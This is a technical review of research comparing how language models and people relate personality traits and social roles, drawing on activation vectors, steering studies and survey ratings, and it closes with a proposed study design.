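Human judgments can be consistent enough to give a high ceiling and still be wrong. Geng and colleagues describe their 0.998 as evidence that people's shared impressions of characters are reproducible, not that they are accurate. A stereotype that most raters share will appear in both halves of the data, so a model would need to reproduce it to reach the ceiling.

A high split-half reliability also doesn't show that different kinds of people agree. Suppose half the raters are conservative and half progressive, and the two groups' tables correlate at 0.4. Large random halves would each contain both groups in similar proportions, so their tables would correlate almost perfectly. But a model that matched the overall average exactly would correlate at only about 0.84 with either group's table (√((1 + 0.4)/2)).

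Researchers can check whether groups of people judge differently by building a table for each group, as *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered* (2026) does for younger and older participants. They can then divide the correlation between the groups' tables by the square root of the product of the tables' reliabilities. If two groups' tables correlate at 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.67, so the groups differ by more than unreliability alone would explain.

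The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. Tan and Deng used a version of it to test whether brain responses to a scene depended on what people were about to rate, such as its safety or its beauty. The corrected similarity was 1.06 overall, and 1.22 in the period when reliability averaged only 0.084. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the excess must come from errors in the estimated reliabilities. Tan and Deng note that this upward bias could hide a real difference of about the same size. The same problem could also arise with small subgroups of raters, so a study needs enough people in each group to show that the groups agree.

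## Do models relate traits to one another as people do?

In the largest comparison so far, Geng and colleagues found that a small language model relates personality traits to one another much as people do, with a Mantel correlation of 0.765 across 385 traits. However, they used the human ratings to choose some of the model's prompts, which could account for part of the agreement. Studies of a handful of broad traits have tested other models, but their results differ on how closely a model's trait vectors are related.

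### Ratings of 2,000 characters

The human data come from the Statistical "Which Character" Personality Quiz, which the Open Source Psychometrics Project runs online. Volunteers say which fictional worlds they know, then rate characters from those worlds on 1-to-100 scales such as cowardly–brave. Each session covers about 20 random combinations of character and scale. By November 2023, the quiz had gathered 77.4 million ratings.

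Geng and colleagues removed scales about age, looks, nationality or occupation, and scales on which few characters scored near either end. That left 414 traits and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings for each pair of trait and character. Each trait has a profile of 2,000 average ratings, one per character. The similarity of two traits is the correlation between their profiles, so traits are similar if the same characters tend to score high on both.

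The volunteers never compared traits directly. The table therefore shows which traits audiences see together in fictional characters, which depends partly on how writers build characters. If fiction has many clever villains, "clever" and "cruel" will look more alike in the table than they would to someone comparing the two words or thinking about colleagues.

To build the model's table, Geng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten scenarios per trait that named neither pole. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct then described what it would do in each scenario while playing characters from the quiz, the five rated highest on the trait's scale and the five rated lowest. It answered three times for each pairing of character and scenario, giving 150 answers per pole. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded those with middling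 scores. For 385 traits, at least ten usable answers remained at each end, enough to compute a trait vector.

### Where the two tables agree

A correlation of 0.765 means that the tables share about 59% of their variation. Excluding near-synonyms lowers the correlation to 0.708 and the shared variation to about 50%. Requiring 20 ratings per combination instead of five gives a correlation of 0.758, so characters with few ratings make little difference.

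Geng and colleagues also measured agreement for each trait by correlating its similarities to the other 384 traits in the model with those in the human data. The median correlation was 0.80 and the mean was 0.74.

| Best-matched traits | Agreement | Worst-matched traits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| empath–psychopath | 0.92 | activist–nonpartisan | −0.14 |
| mad–glad | 0.92 | androgynous–gendered | −0.04 |
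| bitter–sweet | 0.92 | aloof–obsessed | −0.02 |
| open–guarded | 0.92 | insider–outsider | 0.01 |
| positive–negative | 0.92 | chronically single–serial dater | 0.03 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is confined to traits on which the human ratings contain little reliable information. That is plausible for Coke–Pepsi (0.10) and Greek–Roman (0.23), which are also among the traits with the lowest agreement. It is less convincing for leisurely–hurried (0.15) or resigned–resistant (0.20), which are ordinary ways to describe a person. The split-half reliability of 0.865 is an average over all traits, and they don't report it separately for those with the lowest agreement. The model's answers may also contribute to the disagreement. Agreement tended to be lower for traits whose two ends the judge model distinguished less clearly (a correlation of 0.31 between clarity and agreement).

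The overall figure also depends on which traits are included. The Mantel correlation was 0.864 for 112 traits with plenty of strong answers. Including the 29 traits that dropped out for lack of suitable scenarios or answers might well have lowered it.

### Intellect and warmth

A principal component analysis of the 385 trait vectors produced two large components. The first explains 37% of the variance and separates scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise from the rest. The second explains 22% and is strongest in warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind. Geng and colleagues identify these components with the intellectual and social dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in human judgments in 1968. Geng's group built each vector separately and gave the model no information about how traits relate, so the procedure did not impose these dimensions directly.

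The two components dominate the similarity table even more than they dominate the vectors. A component's contribution to the squared entries of the table is proportional to the square of its share of the variance, so together they contribute

0.366² + 0.22² ≈ 0.182

The total for all components is 1 divided by the participation ratio, which is the number of equally strong dimensions that would give the same spread. Geng and colleagues report a ratio of 5.16, so the total is 0.194. Intellect and warmth therefore account for roughly 94% of the table, though this calculation is exact only for a table of dot products, and the real table uses correlations. The figure of 0.765 is mainly evidence that the model arranges traits along these two dimensions as people do. The model could get finer distinctions, such as between two kinds of warmth, quite wrong without lowering the figure much.

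When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from the model's vectors, the Mantel correlation fell to 0.614, so agreement doesn't depend on intellect alone. But by the same arithmetic, warmth makes up about four-fifths of what remains, which makes this a weak test of the finer distinctions. The test is also harsh on the model in one respect, because the human table still contained the intellect dimension, which the model's table could no longer match. Removing both dimensions from both tables would be more informative.

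Other researchers have analysed the human ratings alone. Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026), in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'*, describe six dimensions that explain 74.6% of the variance in 464 of the quiz's scales. The first runs from Fool to Hero and the second from Angel to Demon. *Ousiometrics* (2021) points out that the villainous–heroic scale falls between these two dimensions, because the opposite of a demon is an angel and the opposite of a hero is a fool. Angel–Demon resembles warmth. Fool–Hero overlaps with intellect, but being a hero involves more than being knowledgeable and precise. Geng and colleagues interpreted the model's components by looking at the scales with the largest weights, so it is still uncertain how closely those components match the human dimensions.

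The first component may also partly reflect writing style. One of its strongest scales is small-vocabulary–big-vocabulary, and an ignorant character will write differently from a learned one in any scenario. Izawa and colleagues found their style-related attention heads in layer 20 of the same model, the layer Geng and colleagues used.

### Characters chosen by the same ratings

The way Geng and colleagues chose characters creates a possible circularity. If the same gentle character is among the five highest-rated for both "kind" and "forgiving", its answers go into both trait vectors. Its manner of speaking could then make the vectors more similar even if the model did not relate kindness to forgiveness. Only 877 characters fill the 3,850 places across the 385 traits, so each character appears in about four traits on average. Even if two traits share no characters, both vectors will partly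 represent the difference between heroes and villains if heroes are at one end of both scales and villains at the other.

Geng and colleagues therefore compared prompts that gave only the trait word, only the character's name, or both. They calculated the agreement for the 220 traits that yielded a usable vector with all three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Mantel correlation (220 traits) | Scales with enough usable answers (of 402) | Scales with too few answers at the harmful end (of 54) |
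|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 | 255 | 18 |
| Character only | 0.707 | 310 | 5 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 | 385 | 0 |

The trait-only prompts name no characters, so shared characters, the main worry, cannot explain the correlation of 0.635. At that correlation, the two tables would still share about 40% of their variation. The 220 traits also don't seem unusually easy, since the full method gives a correlation of 0.775 for them and 0.765 for all 385.

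The control does not explain why adding characters raises the correlation by 0.14. Naming a character may help the model express a trait more fully, which would improve the measurement. Trait-only vectors may also be noisier, because fewer of the answers behind them were usable. Or the extra agreement may come from the circularity. That effect could be strong, since the character-only prompts never mention the trait and agreement is still 0.707. The model needs to know how Petyr Baelish behaves, but human raters grouped him with other cunning characters. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw the characters for related traits from separate pools, or let the model pick its own examples of each trait.

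So 0.635 is a reasonable minimum for these 220 traits with this model, and 0.765 and 0.775 may be somewhat too high.

### Harmful traits and the judge model

GPT-4.1-mini checked the scenarios and flagged 54 scales on which one end was ethically worse than the other. With trait-only prompts, 18 of these scales had fewer than ten usable answers at the worse end, which Geng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

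But refusal cannot be the main reason trait-only prompts fail. They failed on 147 of the 402 scales, and at least 93 of those were not among the 54. A single word seems to be a weak instruction for many traits, harmful or not. *PERSONA* gives another reason not to treat all undesirable traits alike. It steered the same Qwen model and had a judge score how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. Steering towards "careless" raised the score from 3 to 96, while equally strong steering towards "self-interested" raised it only from 8 to 21.

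These failures limit what we can conclude from the control. The 220 traits could not include any whose harmful end was missing under trait-only prompts, so the result least open to circularity leaves out some of the harmful traits.

The results also depend on the judge model, because it selects the answers that go into each vector. Geng and colleagues asked four colleagues and acquaintances to label 100 answers from ten randomly chosen scales, without telling them which end the prompt had asked for. The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of the answers, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. According to the annotators, 79% of the answers the judge kept expressed the intended end, 15% were ambiguous and 6% expressed the opposite end. The judge also kept 82% of the answers in which the annotators recognized the intended trait. These figures are rough because they come from only 100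 answers, but they suggest that about a fifth of the answers behind a typical vector do not clearly show the trait. Random mistakes by the judge would lower the measured agreement between models and people on how traits relate, but systematic ones might raise it if GPT-4.1-mini's scoring reflects people's assumptions about which traits go together.

### Recognizing characters from their lines

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the trait vectors work on a different kind of text. They collected at least 300 words of dialogue from Wikiquote for each of 256 characters that they had not used to build the vectors. The model processed the lines without playing a character. They then correlated its average activation for each character with each trait vector, which gave every character a profile of 385 scores to compare with the human ratings.

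The correlation between the two profiles was positive for 243 of the 256 characters, with a median of 0.328 over all traits. The median rose to 0.403 over the 195 traits with a per-trait agreement above 0.8. Geng and colleagues did not look at the dialogue when choosing those traits, but they did use the human ratings, so 0.328 is the safer figure. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* had one of the highest correlations, at 0.77 on the selected traits.

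The test avoids the circularity in the choice of characters, but most of its correlations could be positive even if the model couldn't tell one character from another. Raw activations share a large common component, so the model's profiles for different characters may all look similar, and this would produce positive correlations if the profiles also resembled the average fictional character. Geng and colleagues checked their result by shuffling the traits. That doesn't rule out this explanation, but comparing each profile with the ratings of the wrong characters would. However, they report correlations between 0.50 and 0.73 for a mixture of heroes and villains, which is some evidence against the explanation because a single profile could hardly fit both.

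The model might also recognize famous lines and draw on training text about the character. The failures suggest that this has little effect. Aladdin is at least as famous as most of the others, but the model's profile describes him as studious and disciplined, while people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. The correlation between the profile and people's ratings on the selected traits is −0.26. Little John's lines are blunt, and his profile is cold and self-interested, though people see him as a warm companion (−0.51). Denny Crane, a lawyer in *Boston Legal* whose mind is failing, sounds confident, and his profile is focused and precise (−0.29).

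Geng and colleagues think all 18 negative correlations on the selected traits arise because the activations reflect how a character talks, whereas human raters also know what the character does. Most fictional characters talk and act consistently, but when they don't, the profile matches how the character talks.

### Structure in the words themselves

Earlier researchers had found human-like trait structure in language models without examining how the models act out a trait. Their work is based on the lexical hypothesis, an old idea in psychology that the most important differences between people become words in their language. Psychologists analysed ratings on large sets of such words and arrived at the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

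*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) looked for the same structure in how language models represent trait words, and found that similarities between the words resembled those in human data. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to the probabilities that a model assigns to different trait adjectives as the next word. The five leading factors corresponded to the Big Five and explained 74.3% of the variance. Predicting personality from these factors was up to 21% more accurate than asking a model for scores directly.

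These results make Geng and colleagues' finding more believable, since different methods support the same conclusion. They also raise the question of how much the activations add to word meaning. Geng and colleagues did not compare their result with a lexical baseline, so it is unclear how far 0.765 exceeds what the names of the poles alone would give. The character-only prompts avoid trait words but depend on the human ratings instead.

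### Are trait vectors at right angles?

Several recent studies extracted vectors for only the Big Five and asked whether they were orthogonal, or at right angles. Engineers would like them to be, because adding one vector would then leave the activation's position along the other unchanged. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, adding one unit of either also moves the activation half a unit along the other. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) show under simplifying assumptions that a model can express two traits together if their vectors are orthogonal. In their analysis, if the vectors point in partly opposite directions, adding more of the second undermines the first, and no amount of it lets the model express both traits well.

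People treat traits as related, so a human-like arrangement of them would not be orthogonal. One common account, the Big Two, groups conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism as "stability", and extraversion and openness as "plasticity".

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a pattern of this kind. All four relationships that the Big Two predicts had the right sign, including those between extraversion and openness (cosine 0.682) and between agreeableness and neuroticism (−0.554). But the signs also fit a single dimension from desirable to undesirable, since neuroticism had a negative cosine with each of the other traits, and those four all had positive cosines with one another. Forcing all five vectors to be orthogonal made steering much weaker, apparently because it removed something shared that the traits need.

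*PERSONA* describes its vectors as approximately orthogonal, even though its cosine between calm and dependable was 0.751. Its main evidence for this is an experiment that kept steering towards "outgoing" constant and varied steering towards "compassionate". The agreeableness score rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion moved only from 84 to 86. This is good evidence about one pair of traits, but agreeableness and extraversion had the second-weakest relationship of the ten pairs in Bhandari and colleagues' results, so a test of extraversion and openness might have turned out differently.

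Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also found nearly orthogonal vectors, using a different method. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-question personality test as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each of the test's five trait scores.

The choice between regression and a difference of averages can decide the answer. Suppose a model has one number for extraversion and a separate one for openness, and that the two correlate at 0.6 across characters. Extraverts will then tend to be more open too, so the difference between the average extravert and the average introvert points along (1, 0.6). For openness the difference is (0.6, 1). The cosine between them is

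(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.88

Regression gives (1, 0) for extraversion, because openness doesn't help predict extraversion once the first number is known. It gives (0, 1) for openness, so the cosine between the two is 0. Regression and a difference of averages both correctly describe the same activations. But a difference of averages preserves the tendency of traits to occur together, which the ratings of fictional characters also measure, so it is the better match for Geng and colleagues' human table.

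Frising and Balcells' result is also less secure than the number of characters suggests. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten questions with five possible answers allow only 41 different scores. In a space with thousands of dimensions, very many directions can fit 41 points. However, the method does not fully explain how strongly the trait vectors are related. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trained classifiers, which are closer to regression, on Llama 3 8B, and the vectors for extraversion and openness were still strongly related. They became nearly orthogonal only when the researchers trained each classifier on activations already steered with the earlier vectors. This made it easier to steer several traits at once, but because the training produced the near-orthogonality,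 it does not show how the model itself arranges traits.

Geng and colleagues' 385 vectors are clearly not orthogonal, even though their cosines average almost zero because positive and negative values cancel. The participation ratio is a better guide to the cosines' typical size. If the vectors are about equally long, a ratio of 5.16 implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.44, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in 3,584 dimensions.

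### Beyond one small model

Geng and colleagues studied a single model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. They expect other systems to have the same dimensions because they think the structure is already present in the language people use about one another. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on another model yet.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same quiz with three other small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Zai and colleagues built vectors for eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory, which has little support in current psychology. In all three models, the vectors shared a component, which fits the evidence that trait vectors are not independent. Zai and colleagues did not compare the similarities between vectors with human judgments, and the scores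 for each character came from the models themselves.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) come closest to testing across many models whether traits relate to one another as they do in people. They steered 13 models towards and away from each of the Big Five traits and measured how all five changed in the models' answers. They then checked the four relationships that the Big Two predicts.

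| Pair of traits | Expected relationship | Cosine in Bhandari and colleagues | Models that matched in Blas and colleagues (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 0.334 | 10 |
| agreeableness and neuroticism | negative | −0.554 | 9 |
| extraversion and openness | positive | 0.682 | 4 |
| conscientiousness and neuroticism | negative | −0.411 | 1 |

The models matched the human pattern in 46% of cases, and no model matched all of it. Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But their criterion was strict. They steered both traits in each pair in both directions, and counted a match only if all the resulting correlations had the expected sign. Four independent correlations with random signs would all match only 6% of the time, so 46% is well above chance. Some models gave no usable result for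 conscientiousness and neuroticism.

The last two columns of the table also measure different things. A cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, while Blas and colleagues measured how answers changed under steering, using classifiers that judged each answer without seeing the question. Extraversion and openness have the highest cosine of any pair but moved together as expected in only four models. The Big Two comes from studies of how real people differ, whereas Geng and colleagues used impressions of fictional characters, so a model could match one of these human patterns better than the other.

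## Do models group social roles as people do?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would compute how similar a model's vectors are for every pair of roles in a list, then correlate the results with people's similarity ratings of the same pairs. Geng and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for traits. Koch's participants have already rated all 3,160 pairs of 80 American social groups, so a researcher could have a model play the same groups and compare its vectors with those ratings.

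The evidence so far comes from studies that compare activations with something other than human judgments of similarity, such as the model's own behaviour or the researchers' own ranking of roles. Older studies compare models with people's ratings of one role at a time.

### The closest studies

*PersonaManifold* had three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, play about 2,000 personas. Three quarters were short descriptions of people, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and the rest were literary characters. Each persona answered 150 questions about concrete situations, such as what to do when a stranger cuts in line at a coffee shop. The researchers used the answers to compute how differently any two personas behaved. They then built 10,000 trios, each with an anchor persona, one that behaved much like it, and one that behaved very differently.

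If activations reflect behaviour, the anchor's vector should be closer to that of the persona that behaves like it. Straight-line distance and cosine correctly identified this persona in 60% to 62% of trios, and a distance that follows the curve of the data did so in 66% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those scores are modest given that the trios were meant to be easy. The similar persona came from the 5% closest to the anchor in behaviour, and the different one from the farthest 20%. Six psychology students judged 200 of the trios from the answers, without seeing the persona descriptions, and agreed with the automatic score 86.1% of the time. People could therefore usually see differences that the distances between activations often didn't reflect. One reason may be writing style. The students were told to ignore it and judge only what each persona did, whereas activations contain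 both style and behaviour. The activations also came from a different set of 40 questions, and only from the last token of each answer.

This is better evidence about whether a model's activations match its own behaviour than about whether they match human ideas of a role, because the students compared transcripts that a model had written. If the model played a pediatrician badly, their judgments reflected that poor portrayal.

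*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) sorted six roles from Lu and colleagues' list into a critical family (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and a conformist one (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator). In Gemma 2 27B, the judge's vector was closer to the peacekeeper's, with a cosine of 0.65, than to the skeptic's or the devil's advocate's. But the researchers chose these families themselves, and people might well group judges with peacekeepers too, since both settle disputes. The vectors also ran from the default assistant to each role, so they all share whatever distinguishes role-playing from ordinary answers. Centring them could change which roles are closest.

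### From a worried parent to a head of state

Qin and colleagues made the most detailed study of how models arrange realistic social roles. They asked whether models arrange roles along a distinction from sociology between the micro level of individual lives and the macro level of institutions and nations. They assigned 75 roles to five levels, 15 to each, and had two models write 1,200 answers in every role, following Lu and colleagues' procedure. Their Granularity Axis is the average vector for the top two levels minus the average for the bottom two. The last two columns of the table show each level's average position on this axis.

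| Level | Examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | worried parent, small farmer | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Group | church pastor, community organizer | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| Organization | hospital administrator, museum director | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Institution | central bank governor, education minister | 22.6 | 3.2 |
| Nation or above | head of state, World Bank president | 23.3 | 3.3 |

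The axis had a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component of the role vectors in Qwen and 0.960 in Llama. That component accounts for 52.6% of the variance in Qwen and 42.5% in Llama. This alignment is the strongest part of the evidence, because principal component analysis uses no information about the levels. Some resemblance would arise by chance, but an axis between two random groups of roles would typically have an absolute cosine of roughly 0.6 with a component that accounts for half the variance, far below 0.972.

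The rank correlation between a role's position and its level was about 0.95 in both models. The highest possible value is 0.98, since 15 roles are tied at each level. A model that ordered the lower levels perfectly but mixed the top two levels at random would still reach about 0.93. The averages suggest that the models barely distinguish the top two levels, whose average positions differ by only 3% of the full range. The gap between individuals and groups covers nearly half of the range.

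That large first step may have another explanation. Eight of the 15 individuals have a hardship in their name (worried, frustrated, homesick, anxious, unemployed, overworked, grieving or facing eviction), and none of the other 60 roles does. The axis could therefore partly measure distress. One of Qin and colleagues' controls helps here. They recomputed the correlation for 28 roles with generic names, all from the bottom two levels, and got 0.8644 in both models. With 15 roles tied at one level and 13 at the other, that is exactly the highest possible value:

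√(1 − ((15³ − 15) + (13³ − 13)) / (28³ − 28)) = 0.8644

In both models, every individual in this test fell below every group-level role. This includes individuals whose names suggest no hardship, such as the small farmer and the young apprentice, so distress in the name can't be the whole explanation. However, the researchers' descriptions of several of these roles also emphasize money worries and self-doubt.

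Authority is harder to rule out. Qin and colleagues classified all 15 roles at the institution level as "title-heavy", and none of those at the bottom two levels. They acknowledge that scale, authority, formality and time horizon could all be a single axis. Koch's agency dimension, which covers power, wealth and status, would put these roles in much the same order. The axis may therefore be a dimension already known from human judgments, but nobody has collected the ratings needed to settle this.

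Because the researchers assigned the levels, the study tests a theory about social scale, not whether people find the roles on one level alike. Most people would probably recognize the order if someone explained it, but they might not use it to sort roles. The list includes an overworked nurse, a community health worker, a hospital administrator, a public health commissioner and a global pandemic response coordinator, one at each level. The nurse belongs with the grieving widow by scale, but with the hospital administrator by workplace. Qin and colleagues don't report which of the two is closer to the nurse in the models, but they found that the order of levels was least stable among health roles.

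Their study did include some human judgments. Three graduate students read answers from models that the researchers had steered towards one end of the axis or the other. The students picked the expected answer as more institutional 64% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. This supports the researchers' label for the axis, but the students rated answers and did not compare roles.

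### Why the leading dimension depends on the list

Studies of roles and social groups disagree about which differences matter most.

| Items | Compared by | Main dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts | models (Lu and colleagues) | fantastical characters to office professions; in two of three models, also collective beings to individuals |
| 75 realistic social roles | models (Qin and colleagues) | individuals to institutions |
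| 80 American social groups | people (Koch) | conservative to progressive beliefs; power, wealth and status |
| Social groups on preselected scales | people (Fiske and colleagues) | warmth; competence |

A list of roles can determine the leading dimension by itself, so differences between the lists could explain why models seem to organize roles by resemblance to an assistant and people by warmth and competence. Suppose a model separates fantastical roles from human ones, and institutions from individuals, by the same distance and in unrelated directions. If half the roles on a list are fantastical and one in twenty is an institution, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for fantasy and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for scale (institution or individual), so fantasy comes first. If no roles are fantastical and 40% are institutions, the variance is 0 for fantasy and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for scale, so scale comes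 first even though the model is the same.

The choice of roles probably explains most of the difference between the two model studies. Both used the same 240 questions and nearly the same procedure. The first component was much the same across Lu and colleagues' three models, and across Qin and colleagues' two, so changing the model seems to matter less than changing the list. The default persona was at one extreme of Lu and colleagues' first component, but on the Granularity Axis it was near the organization level in Qwen and the institution level in Llama. Qin and colleagues' list has no roles like ghost or leviathan, so a helpful assistant is no longer an extreme case. A firmer test would run both lists, and then a combined one, through the same model.

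The list of roles may not explain why warmth doesn't come first in either study. Beckmann and Butlin note that the end of the Assistant Axis farthest from the assistant includes a demon and a sage. Most people would surely see those two as very different in warmth or morality. The models do have a warmth dimension, the second component of Geng and colleagues' trait vectors, but it apparently accounts for less of the difference between these roles than their distance from office life does. Neither team chose its roles to vary in warmth, so a list with more kind and cruel characters in otherwise similar positions might make warmth more prominent.

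The leading dimensions leave out much of the variation among roles. *PersonaManifold* estimates that its personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. Professional personas formed dense, overlapping clusters, while fictional characters were scattered far apart. Two systems could share their first two dimensions and still differ in which professions are close together.

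### Older evidence from word meanings

Before language models could play roles, researchers studied the vectors for the words that name roles. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much of the similarity among roles a lexical baseline would capture.

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 Americans about 57 identities, such as judge, nurse, toddler and thug. Respondents rated each identity on 17 dimensions, including how good, powerful and active such people are, their typical age, gender and race, and how strongly they bring to mind institutions such as medicine or the family. Joseph and Morgan compared the answers with word embeddings, such as those from FastText, which represent each word as a fixed vector. To measure gender, for example, they drew a line from "he" to "she"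 and checked where "nurse" fell along it.

The correlation with the survey answers averaged only 0.32 across all the embeddings, methods and dimensions tested, including data from three earlier surveys. With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings correctly ranked 74.9% of the beliefs in the new survey, compared with 50% by chance. They were most accurate for ties to institutions. They did better on good–bad and strong–weak than on active–passive, and much better on gender than on race.

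Most of this variation depended on how much the identities differed, and the more the survey averages varied along a dimension, the more accurately the embeddings captured it (a correlation of 0.91). Joseph and Morgan warn that choosing identities with strong racial associations and weak gender ones might have reversed the result for race and gender. The choice of roles can therefore affect a model's measured agreement with people as well as its leading dimension.

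The strong result for institutions matters most for role studies. If fixed word vectors already contain the tie between doctors and hospitals, then finding that a language model places doctors near nurses is only weak evidence that it groups roles as people do. Agreement between the model and people on whether a surgeon is more like a judge or a paramedic would be more informative, because a surgeon is closer to a judge in power but closer to a paramedic in workplace.

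Later researchers replaced fixed vectors with models that take context into account. Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022), in *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*, trained BERT to predict affect-control ratings from sentences such as "happy employee greets bossy employer". They tested it on 139 identities it had not seen in training. The table compares its predictions with the survey ratings, and compares those ratings with three older surveys for the identities they share.

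| Compared with the 2012–2014 survey | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's predictions | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Indiana survey, 2002–2003 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Texas survey, 1998 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| North Carolina survey, 1978 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

BERT did as well as two of the surveys on activity and somewhat worse on the other two dimensions. The surveys are only a rough guide to how well a model could do, since some of the differences between them must reflect real changes in attitudes over three decades.

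High correlations on each scale don't guarantee accurate distances between roles. BERT's typical errors on the three scales were 0.77, 0.76 and 0.68. If the errors for two roles are independent, the predicted profiles of two roles with identical ratings would typically be this far apart:

√(2 × (0.77² + 0.76² + 0.68²)) ≈ 1.8

That is more than the distance of 1.42 between a tutor and a student in Asghar and colleagues' ratings. Errors for closely related roles are probably similar and partly cancel, so the true figure may be lower, but a table of distances built from these predictions would still be quite noisy. Mostafavi and colleagues also trained the model on human ratings, so their result shows that a model can learn to extract this information from text, not that BERT already arranged roles as people do.

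### Asking models directly

A simpler approach is to ask a model to rate social groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared models' ratings with people's and found a strong rank correlation for competence and a moderate one for warmth. The models were more positive overall, with average ratings between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while people's ranged from 2 to 4. If models mainly raise their ratings of groups that people dislike, a similarity table would place those groups too close to popular ones. Compressing all the ratings equally wouldn't affect the table much.

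A model's stated opinions may also differ from what its activations contain. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". When the researchers sent a message back as if from a user and asked the model for its impression of that user, the answer matched the original trait 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models called almost everyone warm and competent. Yet simple classifiers trained on the activations identified the trait 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. This suggests that a table of stated similarities can't stand in for one computed from activations, although the study tested models' impressions of users, not how they arrange roles.

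Deas and McKeown also cite earlier work in which warmth and competence explained 54% to 63% of the variance in the stereotypes that models generate. Those two dimensions therefore matter in models' descriptions of groups, but they leave more than a third of the variance unexplained.

Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, applied RSA to stated similarities by asking OpenAI's models to rate every pair of 67 words from 0 to 100. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.70 and GPT-3.5's at 0.46. But only five of the words name a kind of person (child, man, woman, dancer and chef), so just 10 of the 2,211 pairs compare two people. The other words name animals, plants, objects, places and body parts, and a model could score well by keeping these categories apart. GPT-4's simulated participants also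 agreed with one another more than real people do. Both models are several generations old. Schiekiera and colleagues have since compared eight newer models' responses to 5,000 nouns with the underlying activations, but there is still no equivalent study for roles.

Researchers can also have a model answer a survey in different roles and compare the answers. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with five models and placed each occupation on a map of cultural values built from international surveys. Judges, police officers, military officers and corrections officers were often near one another and away from most other occupations. Many people would recognize this grouping by authority. But pastors moved towards Latin America on the map, while chaplains stayed near the English-speaking countries, even though the two jobs are very similar. Such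 a map compares jobs only by the answers a model gives for each one to questions about values, and people also consider other things when they compare jobs.

### The study nobody has run

A direct study could start with about 60 roles, ten from each of six fields such as medicine, law, religion, family life, crime and fantasy. That makes 1,770 pairs, of which 270 are within a field. Each field should include powerful and powerless roles, and kind and cruel ones, so that roles in the same field don't all have similar status or warmth. In Qin and colleagues' list, authority rises with scale, which makes the two hard to separate.

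The survey that Mostafavi and colleagues used covers 929 identities. Researchers could draw most of the roles from it at random within each field, which would make the findings easier to generalize to other roles. The survey already includes profile ratings, although the fantastical roles would probably need new ones.

The study also needs direct similarity judgments, because profiles miss ties such as the one between a doctor and a hospital. If each person arranged 30 randomly chosen roles on a screen, about 80 people would give 20 judgments per pair. Three groups, such as conservative Americans, progressive Americans and people from another country, would require about 250 participants. Researchers should build a separate table for each group. They should ask participants which roles are alike, rather than which go together, or participants may put the judge next to the criminal.

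Collecting the model's data takes little computing time. Qin and colleagues needed 20 to 30 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate 91,200 answers and extract the activations. At that rate, 1,200 answers for each of 60 roles would take 16 to 24 hours with a model of similar size. The researchers should build two tables from different prompts and questions to see how stable the model's arrangement of roles is, and choose the layer before looking at the human data. They could also ask the same model to rate the similarity of all 1,770 pairs, to check whether its ratings match the similarities in its activations.

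One lexical baseline should use fixed word embeddings, and another should use the model's own activations for each role name in an ordinary sentence. The sentence is needed because many role names have other meanings. For example, in the survey that Mostafavi and colleagues used, people rated a judge at 1.15 for goodness but the act of judging someone at −1.83.

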